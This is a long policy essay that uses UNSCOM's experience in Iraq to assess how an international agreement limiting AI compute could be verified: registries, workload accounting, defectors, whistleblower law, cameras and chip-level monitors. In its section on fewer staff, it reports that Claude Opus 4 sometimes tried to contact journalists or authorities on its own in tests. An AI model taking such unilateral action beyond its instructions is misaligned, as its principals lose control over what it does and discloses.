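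A government could declare ownership through a chip registry, a database that gives each chip's identifying number, owner and location. Baker and colleagues consider a registry helpful but not strictly necessary. Its main advantage is that inspectors could check individual entries. If 1 per cent of registered chips were not at their listed locations, inspectors who checked 300 random entries would have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one chip missing. They would have to check before the owner could move chips to fill the gaps, and they would not find unregistered chips this way.

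### Matching declared work to capacity

Compute accounting means checking that declared workloads add up to what a known set of chips could have done. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days if it ran at 40 per cent of peak. If the operator declares permitted work that adds up to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations are unexplained. That is about a third of the total, and enough for a large secret training run.

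The operator might say that some of the chips sat idle or did non-AI work, such as weather forecasting. It might also say that inefficient software held the chips to 26 per cent of their peak speed, which would make its figures add up. Iraq may have tried something similar in July 1995, when UNSCOM suspected it of adjusting its consumption figures to account for the missing growth media.

To test such a claim, verifiers could rerun a randomly chosen part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, starting from saved intermediate results. They would check whether the results matched and how long the work took. If it ran at 40 per cent of peak, the operator would have to explain why its own chips had been so slow. Power meters at the data centre could give a separate estimate of how heavily the chips had been used. But if the operator had written slow software on purpose, the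 rerun would be slow too. Verifiers would need to estimate how fast the work should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. UNMOVIC drew a similar lesson from Al Hakam, where it thought inspectors had needed specialists in making animal feed to tell them whether the plant made sense as a feed factory.

AI verifiers could have one advantage over UNSCOM if an agreement required developers to submit a digital fingerprint of each log as they create it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Developers could keep the logs secret, but they could not quietly replace them years later, as Iraq did with its delivery documents. They could still falsify a log when they first write it.

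Verifiers would also have to decide how to raise a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the chips or partial penalties. The Iraqi experience suggests that verifiers should ask for the complete accounts before disclosing the gap. If they began by saying that a third of the capacity was missing, the operator would know how much work to invent.

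### Sales records, customs records and smuggling

UNSCOM's balance depended on the suppliers' figures. From 1994 UNSCOM worked with the IAEA on a permanent version of this check, which the Security Council approved in March 1996. Iraq and exporting countries' governments would each report every shipment of goods that could have both permitted and banned uses. A joint office would compare the reports, and inspectors would examine the goods on arrival and make surprise visits to border posts. UNSCOM expected no more than 2,000 such shipments in a normal year.

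Similar rules for AI chips would require sellers to report each chip they ship and buyers to report each chip they receive. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks sales of American defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. They also suggest that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, so that governments can compare the payments with customs data. A buyer can get around bank reports by using shell companies, as Iraq did when it bought weapons technology.

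These records are only as good as the sellers' knowledge of where their products end up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have moved chips there through other countries. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know, even when the seller is an American company and the US government is trying to stop the trade. A registry based on the original sales records would place many of those chips in the wrong country.

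Suppliers also have to be independent of the declaring state. UNSCOM got its media figures from foreign companies with no reason to protect Iraq. China buys foreign chips but also makes its own, and its manufacturers could not easily contradict their government. Chinese officials might also distrust American sales records about American data centres. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose inspecting chip factories to find out how many chips they produce. This is easier because few companies can make advanced chips, but inspections that start after an agreement would miss chips already sold.

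UNSCOM had similar gaps. Records it obtained in 1995 showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment. In January 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about what Iraq had bought abroad.

### One per cent of a very large stock

The 17 missing tonnes were more than 40 per cent of the 1988 shipment, so UNSCOM did not need precise figures. AI verifiers would have to find much smaller discrepancies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, 2022 chips that can each perform up to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The total has grown since.

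One per cent of 15 million chips is 150,000, three quarters of the number in xAI's Colossus in early 2025. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a run of about 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, nearly five times a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. At a single site they would need about 225 MW, 1.5 times Tarmiya's supply, but a violator could spread them over many sites.

A single country's share would be smaller. If a state declared 3 million chips and its records were wrong by 1 per cent, 30,000 chips would be missing. They could complete a run of about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, just under the same limit, or 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in a year. Verifiers who could not accept losing track of 30,000 chips would need records accurate to better than 1 per cent.

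Keeping an accurate registry of chips is hard because companies resell them, return faulty ones and move them between buildings, and the registry would have to track all of this. Small discrepancies of different kinds could also add up, for example if a state hid some chips and misreported the use of others. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each kind of discrepancy at half the size that would matter overall.

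### Where chips differ from growth media

Chips are easier to verify than growth media in some ways, because laboratories use up media while a chip can work for years. Inspectors can ask a state to produce any chip it says it still has, whereas Iraq could say that hospitals had used the media or rioters had burned it. A state could similarly claim that missing chips had broken. If 3 per cent of a stock of 3 million failed each year, the owners would write off 90,000 chips, three times as many as in the example above. An agreement could require a chip to stay on the registry until inspectors had the broken chip in hand.

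Because chips can be reused, an operator could also cheat without any chip going missing. It could use registered chips for forbidden work between two inspections and have them all in place for the count, whereas Iraq could not have used its growth media for weapons and put it back in the store before inspectors weighed it. Inspectors would find the registry accurate and would have to catch the violation through the workload accounts. A developer could also rent chips in another country, where its own government's declaration would not cover them.

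Because growth media is used up in production, UNSCOM could treat the missing 17 tonnes as a limit on how much agent Iraq might have made from it, however long the dispute lasted. A hidden stock of chips sets no such limit, because chips can be reused. The same 30,000 chips would do twice as much forbidden work in two years as in one, so a gap in the chip records becomes more serious the longer it stays open.

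## Hussein Kamel's defection and reliance on human sources

On 7 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad after a quarrel with Saddam's son Uday, and reached Jordan the next day. Within ten days Iraq had admitted putting biological agents into weapons. UNSCOM soon had a witness who knew more about the banned programmes than almost anyone else, but it had to decide how much of his account to believe.

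### The defection and the chicken farm

Kamel's flight changed Iraq's behaviour before he had told the inspectors anything. Iraq had been threatening to end all cooperation on 31 August unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. According to the United Nations, an Iraqi general wrote to Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, on 13 August, inviting him back to Baghdad and claiming that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information. Tariq Aziz withdrew the threat a day later. Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times, in *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N.* (2003), that Aziz had phoned in a panic and begged him to visit Baghdad before seeing Kamel.

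Ekeus agreed. On 17 August Iraq told him it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and over the next two days it admitted making its own engines for Scud-type missiles. But it gave him no documents, and on 20 August he complained publicly. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, the same general asked him to stop at a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house the team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned components. UNSCOM estimated there were well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme.

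Tucker wrote that the material weighed about 40 tons and cited UNSCOM's report to the Security Council, but that report gives no weight. Half a million sheets of ordinary paper weigh about 2.5 tonnes, so most of the 40 tons must have been something else. The IAEA recorded more than a hundred trunks and boxes at the farm, along with "ton quantities" of metals, which may account for the difference.

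Iraq said Kamel had hidden all this without the leadership's knowledge, but Ekeus did not believe it. *Iraqi spy in arms inspection team* (Cockburn, 1995) cited sources in Amman who said a farm worker had seen security forces bring the papers on 11 August, after Kamel had fled. Iraq had claimed to have destroyed everything, but it later admitted that in 1991 a "high authority" had told the weapons sites to pack their important documents and give them to the security services.

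The boxes held no files from the headquarters of Iraq's military industries or from the defence ministry, so the inspectors saw only what somebody else had selected. Even so, evidence in the documents led Iraq to admit to a much larger programme for VX, a nerve agent, and in December the United Nations (1995) reported that the documents had considerably speeded up its checks.

### Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone

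Ekeus met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August. Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM missile expert, and Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq, accompanied Ekeus. Smidovich took the notes, which the UN later released as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995).

Kamel could add little about biological weapons, because Iraq had admitted having a program five days earlier. When Ekeus asked whether there had been any missile warheads, Kamel said there had been very few. He then agreed to a figure of 25, but this was weak evidence because Ekeus had suggested the number.

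Kamel's more surprising claim was that Iraq no longer had any weapons. He said he had ordered all the chemical weapons destroyed, and added, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." When Zifferero asked about current nuclear work, Kamel said there was none, although blueprints survived on microfiche. He also said that Iraq had kept missile designs and moulds, and that the Special Guards had hidden two launchers as a first step towards resuming production.

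The Iraq Survey Group established nine years later that Kamel was largely right. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of an official US inquiry into the intelligence failure, summarised the group's findings. It reported that Saddam had ordered Kamel to destroy the biological stocks in 1991 because UNSCOM's inspections were more intrusive than Saddam had expected.

In 1995, though, the inspectors had good reasons for caution. Smidovich told Kamel that they had found no traces of the destruction. Kamel said at one point that it had happened after inspections began and at another that it had happened before. He also denied that Iraq had flight-tested chemical or biological warheads, then said there might have been a chemical test. About five weeks later, UNSCOM learned of three. Kamel had political ambitions and had spent years hiding the programmes he was now describing. Ekeus doubted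 that everything was gone but thought Kamel might have believed it was.

The inspectors had little time to question him further. Other exiles shunned Kamel, and in February 1996 he accepted Saddam's promise of forgiveness and went home, where he was killed soon after he arrived.

American officials continued to cite Kamel. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said that testimony from defectors, including Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, showed that Iraq had resumed its nuclear effort, although Kamel had told the inspectors the opposite. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the Security Council that Iraq had admitted to its VX only after Kamel's defection. Neither mentioned Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* pointed out that Kamel was best known for exposing Iraq's deceptions.

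*Newsweek* obtained the notes and published Kamel's statement in its 3 March 2003 issue. According to Democracy Now!, the CIA called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", and *Newsweek* claimed that the inspectors had kept quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. If so, the tactic made sense in 1995, but it kept the public from learning that the best-placed defector had supported Iraq's account.

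### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

While officials quoted only parts of Kamel's evidence, they accepted almost everything from a much worse source. American intelligence gave the code name "Curveball" to an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Germany's intelligence service handled him and refused to let the Americans question him, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The Germans sent summaries to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency did not try to check who he was or how he knew what he claimed to know.

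The WMD Commission described several warnings about Curveball. The Germans had said that he spoke no English, but the one American official who met him, in May 2000, found that he spoke it very well and appeared to be hung over. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile units used. Analysts discounted this evidence, suggesting that Iraq might have built the wall to deceive them. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the German intelligence service told a CIA division chief over lunch that talking to Curveball would be a waste of time and that he might be a fabricator.

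CIA officials argued about Curveball at a meeting that December. One said that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he could have found some of the technical detail in public sources. The analyst responsible for the subject replied that his information was detailed, technically sound and confirmed by another source. The analyst prevailed, and Powell, who never heard the doubts, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories. Both main official US investigations traced the claim principally to Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. The Iraq Survey Group found no mobile weapons programme and concluded that two trailers captured in 2003 had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

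The official prewar US estimate cited several sources for its claim about mobile laboratories. Besides Curveball there were only three, and each had supplied a single report. One later recanted. Another was a known fabricator, but his report stayed in circulation because nobody had recalled it.

A simple ratio shows why these reports should have counted for less:

*strength of evidence = chance of seeing it if the story is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the story is false.*

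The weight of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the source is truthful divided by how probable it is if he is lying. A photograph of a building that Curveball had described had a ratio close to 1, because if he had once been there, he could have described it accurately and still lied about what happened inside. The wall blocking the route he said trucks had used was much more likely if he was lying, so it should have lowered confidence in his account. Suppose that analysts start with even odds that a claim is true and hear it from three independent sources, each with a ratio of 3. The odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. If all the reports come from one man whose whole account has a ratio of 3, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, however many reports he gives.

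The analysts also treated a lack of evidence as support for their belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. A CIA memorandum on the mobile laboratories argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". By that reasoning, no inspection could have counted in Iraq's favour. Officials evidently judged both defectors by how well their accounts fitted this belief, so they discounted Kamel's most important statement and accepted Curveball's.

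### Watched interviews and a planted interpreter

Kamel could talk fairly freely because he was in Jordan. Inside Iraq, according to Tucker, government escorts called "minders" accompanied every site visit and videotaped the interviews. They sometimes stopped workers from answering, and they pressed those who spoke English to use an interpreter. Officials who had spoken fluent English on other occasions pretended not to understand it. Inspectors could usually interview only a few senior engineers at each site.

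Interviews still produced some of UNSCOM's breakthroughs. Its staff questioned the same scientists repeatedly over several years and pressed them on contradictions with evidence from other sources. Even carefully coached officials sometimes let something slip. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), Ekeus said that a name mentioned casually by a defector might mean nothing to an outsider but be decisive for UNSCOM, which had the rest of the puzzle.

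Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview people without Iraqi minders, and to take witnesses and their families out of Iraq to do so. But in January 2003 Hans Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and that none would talk unless an Iraqi official was present or the meeting took place at Iraq's monitoring office. Scientists who expected to stay in Iraq wanted proof that they had not revealed anything.

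Iraqi agents also spied on the inspectors, bugging their hotel rooms and offices and tapping their telephones. According to Cockburn, who drew on the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and on Jordanian security sources, Kamel at first refused to talk when he met Ekeus in Amman because he recognised the UN team's Syrian translator as one of his own agents. Ekeus's spokesman called the allegation serious and said the UN was investigating it. The incident does not appear in the UN's notes from 22 August, which list an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. That would fit with the team having replaced its own interpreter.

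If the story is true, Iraq had someone in the room when inspectors discussed where to go next. Tucker reported that inspectors after 1992 kept arriving at suspect sites to find them cleared out, and he blamed leaks. That was a reasonable conclusion in 1996, but Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons by then, so some of those sites were probably empty because there had been nothing to remove.

### Would anyone report a secret AI project?

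Baker and colleagues propose verifying an AI agreement partly through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Wasil and colleagues also list whistleblowers among the methods that don't need the suspected state's cooperation. Any lessons drawn from the Iraqi cases for these proposals are inferences.

The value of whistleblowers would depend partly on how many people know about a violation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, listed about 200 authors on its December 2024 report on V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 chips in about two months. Iraq's biological weapons programme had a staff of similar size, and no intelligence tip exposed any of its sites in four years.

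The programme had about 150 scientists and technicians, so those four years amount to about 600 person-years without a successful report. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of successfully reporting the programme in any year, the chance of no successful report would have been about 0.2 per cent. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would have been about 55 per cent. The Iraqi record therefore fits the lower figure much better. The table applies both figures to a secret AI project that lasts two years.

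| People who know about the project | Chance of at least one report, at 1 in 1,000 per person a year | Chance at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 98% |
| 50 | 10% | 63% |
| 20 | 4% | 33% |

These numbers are based on the assumption that people decide independently, which is probably false, because one arrest can frighten a whole laboratory into silence and one successful escape may encourage others. Secrecy within the project lowers the numbers further. A technician replacing failed chips may not know which model is running on them, and an engineer may think that the government has approved the work. An agreement would have more potential witnesses if its rules were simple enough for ordinary staff to recognise a breach and every party had to tell its AI workers about them.

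Kamel, a member of the ruling family, defected after falling out with a rival, so his case does not suggest that insiders will speak out of conscience. He could also leave the country in a convoy of cars, while a junior engineer would have had a much harder time getting out. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement might be lucky enough to get a defector like Kamel, but they could not plan on it.

### What current laws protect

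Recent laws protect some AI whistleblowers, mainly in places that are already fairly open. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

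The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The European Commission opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

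None of these laws was written for a secret government project. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. An American who told foreign inspectors about a classified training run could face prosecution under the Espionage Act. In China, a court could treat a report to an international inspectorate as espionage, which can carry the death penalty in the most serious cases.

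An AI agreement could require every party to make it legal to report violations. Inspectors could check whether a government had passed the law, but a government willing to break the main agreement would probably punish informants anyway. Safe passage would be more useful, because other states could provide it without the violator's consent. They could promise in advance to resettle whistleblowers and their families, whom the violator could otherwise use as hostages.

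Rewards also attract fabricators. One CIA official noted that Curveball became less helpful once he had secured the right to stay in Germany, and suspected that he had embellished his story while he still needed help. An inspectorate could protect informants early, since a genuine one may be in danger, but pay them only after other evidence had confirmed the tip.

### Interviewing AI staff and using intelligence tips

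If existing treaties are a guide, AI inspectors would also have to interview people with minders present. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility, but only with representatives of the inspected state in the room. AI companies would have a legitimate reason to want the same rule, since their engineers know valuable trade secrets and sometimes military secrets.

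Inspectors could get more out of monitored interviews by choosing the witnesses themselves. Suppose 3 of the 200 people at a developer know about a forbidden project and would give something away under questioning. If inspectors interviewed 40 people at random, they would have about a 49 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. If managers chose the 40, the inspectors would probably meet none of the three. Interviewing many people would also protect an informant, because the government could not tell from the list of interviewees who had talked.

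Inspectors should ask questions whose answers they can check against records, as UNSCOM did. AI inspectors could ask several engineers separately when a training run crashed, how many chips it used and which team restarted it, then compare their answers with power records and the developer's logs. A state can coach its staff to deny a secret run, but it is harder to coach 40 people to agree on hundreds of small facts about what the chips were doing instead.

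An AI inspectorate would be an even more attractive target for spies than UNSCOM was, because its staff might see details of valuable models as well as inspection plans. Modern translation software could reduce the need for local interpreters, but inspectors would have to run it on their own equipment and trust the company that made it, which might come from one of the states under inspection.

Intelligence agencies would probably supply many of the tips, and inspectors would rarely meet the people behind them. Governments could avoid the mistake made over Curveball without revealing their sources. They could give each source a fixed code, so that the inspectorate would know whether five reports came from five people or one. They could also say whether they had questioned the source directly, and they would have to notify the inspectorate whenever they withdrew a report. If two governments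 were relying on the same defector, a neutral official could compare the codes without learning the defector's name.

### Fewer staff, fewer witnesses

Developers increasingly write code and run experiments with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If agents take over most of this work, a secret project will presumably need fewer people. In the table above, cutting the number of people who know from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a report from 33 per cent to 4 per cent. A government could also fill 20 positions with people it trusted completely. But each of the 20 would probably know far more about the project than one engineer in 200, so a single defector could reveal almost all of it.

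The agents might also leave evidence. They produce detailed logs, and some models have tried to report wrongdoing. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact journalists or the authorities in tests where it saw evidence of serious misconduct and had instructions to act boldly. A government running a secret project would train its models not to do this and cut them off from outside networks. Inspectors who questioned such an agent would also have no easy way to tell whether someone had altered its answers, so those answers would be even less reliable than a coached scientist's.

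A smaller staff would also make a secret project harder to detect from the absence of its researchers, a clue that doesn't depend on human sources. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and he concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb. AI inspectors could watch for leading researchers who stop publishing or leave their jobs without appearing anywhere else. A secret project that recruited 200 specialists would probably leave a noticeable gap, but one that recruited 20 might not.

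## Cameras and tags at declared factories, 1994 to 1998

UNSCOM spent most of its effort reconstructing Iraq's old weapons programmes, but it also had to make sure that Iraq did not start new ones. The Security Council approved a plan for this in Resolution 715 of October 1991. Iraq would keep its ordinary factories, including many that could have made weapons, and UN inspectors would monitor them for as long as the Council wanted. Proposals for monitoring AI data centres are much the same, because a limit on AI development would leave most data centres running.

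### How UNSCOM set up the system

After accepting the plan, Iraq sent its first declarations of dual-use sites in mid-January 1994, as the United Nations reported that year. UNSCOM compared them with its own findings, drew up a list of sites and sent a team to each. The teams recorded equipment that could help make weapons, decided where cameras should go, and wrote instructions for later inspectors. Iraq had to update its declarations every six months.

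UNSCOM started with missile factories. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), it made 32 initial inspections, put 41 cameras in 15 sites and tagged 182 pieces of equipment. It also tagged the shorter-range missiles that Iraq could keep, so that inspectors could more easily notice if someone altered or swapped one. A resident team began work in August 1994, and the cameras were in regular use by September, eight months after Iraq's first declarations.

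UNSCOM extended the system to chemical and biological plants in 1995. According to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000), which summarised a CIA report, UNSCOM installed 30 cameras at seven of these plants and 23 air samplers at 15 chemical sites. Sensors beside the cameras detected tampering. Staff in a former hotel in Baghdad watched the pictures and could send a team if a plant's equipment seemed to have changed.

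Inside Iraq, UNSCOM concentrated on production methods that Iraqi engineers had already mastered. Import and export notices, which Security Council Resolution 1051 made compulsory, would cover the items that Iraq still had to buy abroad. UNSCOM expected these notices to matter most after sanctions ended, since the sanctions already banned much of the trade.

The full cost is hard to state because governments paid for much of it directly. According to Tucker, Germany supplied transport aircraft, helicopters and pilots for the first five years, the United States lent a U-2 reconnaissance plane, and governments lent hundreds of experts. In 1999 a UN panel was still asking for "a long-term, adequate and independent source of funding".

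### What the monitors caught

The monitors caught few violations. The best-known incident was in November 1997, while Iraq was blocking inspections. Richard Butler told the Security Council that Iraq had moved dual-use equipment out of the cameras' view, and that someone had covered lenses and turned off lights. He warned that Iraq could, within hours, adapt fermenters, the vessels in which factories grow bacteria, to produce starter cultures for a biological weapon. The monitors could tell that something had changed, but no inspector could visit the sites to find out what.

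The monitors also missed some of Iraq's purchases. In November 1995 Jordanian officials stopped a shipment of Russian-made missile guidance parts on its way to Iraq, and divers later pulled similar parts out of the Tigris near Baghdad. The cameras in the missile factories had been running for more than a year by then, but they could not show what Iraq was buying.

Hatt (2001), who had been a British member of UNSCOM's commission for about three years, recalled in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that the monitoring "often seemed to be a futile endeavour" compared with the inspections. This judgement may be too harsh. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had largely given up its banned programmes, so the cameras may have had little to detect. That also means nobody knows how they would have performed against a government that was trying hard to rebuild such programmes.

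### Unknown sites and short production runs

UNSCOM could put cameras only in places it knew about. According to the United Nations' *Report of the First Panel* (1999), UNSCOM had kept monitoring separate from its search for old weapons, partly to make monitoring less intrusive. It assumed that Iraq would first disclose everything it had done. In April 1995 UNSCOM credited Iraq with "full cooperation" in setting up the monitoring system, four months before Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents.

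Gaps in UNSCOM's knowledge of Iraq's past work also affected what it monitored. Iraq said it had never run experiments with UDMH, a rocket fuel that can improve an engine's performance, but UNSCOM had evidence of such experiments. If Iraqi engineers had mastered the fuel, UNSCOM would have needed to change its missile monitoring to cover it.

Even a known factory could switch to forbidden work and back. In a 1992 interview that Tucker quotes, Rolf Ekeus said a chemical production line could make warfare agents "for one or two months or even less" and then return to a permitted product. Missile factories posed a similar problem, because legal work on short-range missiles gave Iraq an excuse to import parts that would also fit longer-range ones.

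### After the inspectors left

Ekeus said in 1996 that the UN might have to monitor Iraq for 20 years. The monitoring system lasted a little over four years, ending when the inspectors left on 16 December 1998. The CIA reported that Iraq had dismantled the video system by August 2000. The agency had found no hard evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programmes, but admitted that this was difficult to judge without access.

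The UN panel wanted a stronger system that would also include searches for old weapons and regular inspections of military sites. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that it would be "if anything, more intrusive" than the old one. UNMOVIC rebuilt much of the inventory when inspectors returned in 2002, then lost track of it again after they left. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that it had only "a snapshot" of the situation in March 2003. The United Nations (2005) estimated that 109 sites had held about 7,900 dual-use items, and its staff could not tell from outside whether equipment was still in the undamaged buildings.

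### Security features inside AI chips

Some AI chips already have security features that could serve as built-in monitors. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless its software has an approved signature. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip is working on it and can produce a signed report of the software in use. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could build on such features to make chips log their work. They think this would give verifiers a more detailed view than any other method.

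Engineers designed confidential computing to protect a customer's data from the company running the machine, but under an AI agreement, whoever runs the machine is the party that might cheat. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their reports. They could then also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not claim that these features resist physical attacks, which a government could carry out in any data centre it owns.

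Scale is another obstacle. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing did not yet cover work shared among several AI chips. Nvidia has since announced a version for a rack of 72 chips, but a frontier training run uses many thousands. Each side would also have to trust the other's manufacturers. Baker and colleagues list checking that a finished chip matches its published design as an open problem.

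A chip could also count the operations it performs, which would give verifiers a direct check on a training cap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty, including this one, were the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults and are easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, verifiers might have had it between late 2031 and 2034.

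Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could also require a software update about every three months and block the chip until it received one.

Iraq could switch off UNSCOM's cameras and still use its factories, whereas a government that expelled AI inspectors could lose the use of its chips within months if somebody else had the power to shut them down. That power is also the main objection to the idea, and Ansari expects many states to reject a system that includes it. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing control of the rules among several governments. This would reduce the danger of one rival abusing the power, but a state could still fear that the others would act together.

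### Taps on the links between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and a device on the cables between them could copy that traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out one way to use the copies, in which the operator commits to its records in advance and verifiers pick random samples to check in a facility with no outside connections. The records could link each calculation to a particular machine and time, so verifiers could distinguish training from serving customers, or confirm that a data centre was running only approved models.

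Baker and colleagues think that some taps could work with existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around them. Engineers still have to develop suitable taps or find existing ones. Researchers also need a reliable way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. A tap between servers would miss work small enough to fit inside one server.

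Amodo is developing tools of this kind. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it asked companies and governments which claims they most wanted to check, because some tools can check only one claim. UNSCOM's engineers had clearer instructions because the Security Council had already listed what Iraq could not have.

### Power sensors and repeated work

Power meters and other analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as electricity use, without reading any data. They complement the reruns of declared work described in the Al Hakam section. Rerunning a sample can show that a declared job was real, while the meters can show that there was spare capacity for an undeclared one.

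Published tests of such monitoring are encouraging but limited. Ansari reports that programs trained to recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic were 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model. At that rate, the programs would mislabel about 50 jobs a month at a data centre running 1,000, even if the operator were honest. No one had systematically tested the programs against an operator trying to disguise its work, and no published study had measured how often power monitoring alone mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

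According to Baker and colleagues, the missing pieces include tamper-proof cases for servers, small computer clusters that both sides trust to do the reruns, and tests that would expose code written to fool a partial rerun. Even with all of these, an odd reading, like a covered camera lens in 1997, would show inspectors where to go, but they would still need permission to enter.

### Could governments have this within a few years?

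Harack, Trager and colleagues, a team led from Oxford University, are more hopeful about the timetable. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but that states could do so after five years of serious effort. They mainly proposed that governments install purpose-built verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where they could analyse the evidence without exposing each other's secrets.

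This is compatible with Ansari's slower estimate if the devices sit outside the chips, because governments would not have to wait for new chips. But it is still a judgement about engineering that nobody has demonstrated at scale. UNSCOM needed eight months to get its missile cameras working, even though it was using familiar equipment in a country that had lost a war.

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, for example that developers could spread training across small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, governments would need to install devices at far more sites, and a violator could more easily leave a site undeclared. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about rules for AI-enabled weapons, which they expect to remain difficult to verify even after five years.

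On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on what the two countries could do together. The paper discusses three approaches to verification that it presents as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by the names, oversight relies on people and institutions, as UNSCOM did with its resident teams. Proof would come from technical evidence that a developer produces about its own work, and infrastructure-based checks would monitor chips and data centres.

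Cryptographic methods let one side run an agreed program on private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, according to Lawfare. Ansari reports that the best-known method, the zero-knowledge proof, requires too much extra computing to cover a large training run, so verifiers would still have to rerun samples.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that governments and companies would have to help test them. They also examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, which the two presidents did not do for their November understanding on human control of military operations. UNSCOM could install its cameras whether or not Iraq trusted them, but neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a device that the other had built alone. Joint research, which also interests Shih and colleagues, addresses this problem.

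### Breakout time for factories and for models

Monitoring is useful only if it gives other governments time to react. At chemical plants, Ekeus worried about production runs of a month or two. Biological weapons could be produced faster, and the 1999 UN panel thought Iraq could make agents "quickly and in volume" with simple equipment.

An AI violation can take months or minutes, depending on the stage. Training a large model might take 90 days. A trained model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which someone could copy in about 13 minutes over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second. Eight high-end chips from 2024 would have enough memory to run the copy.

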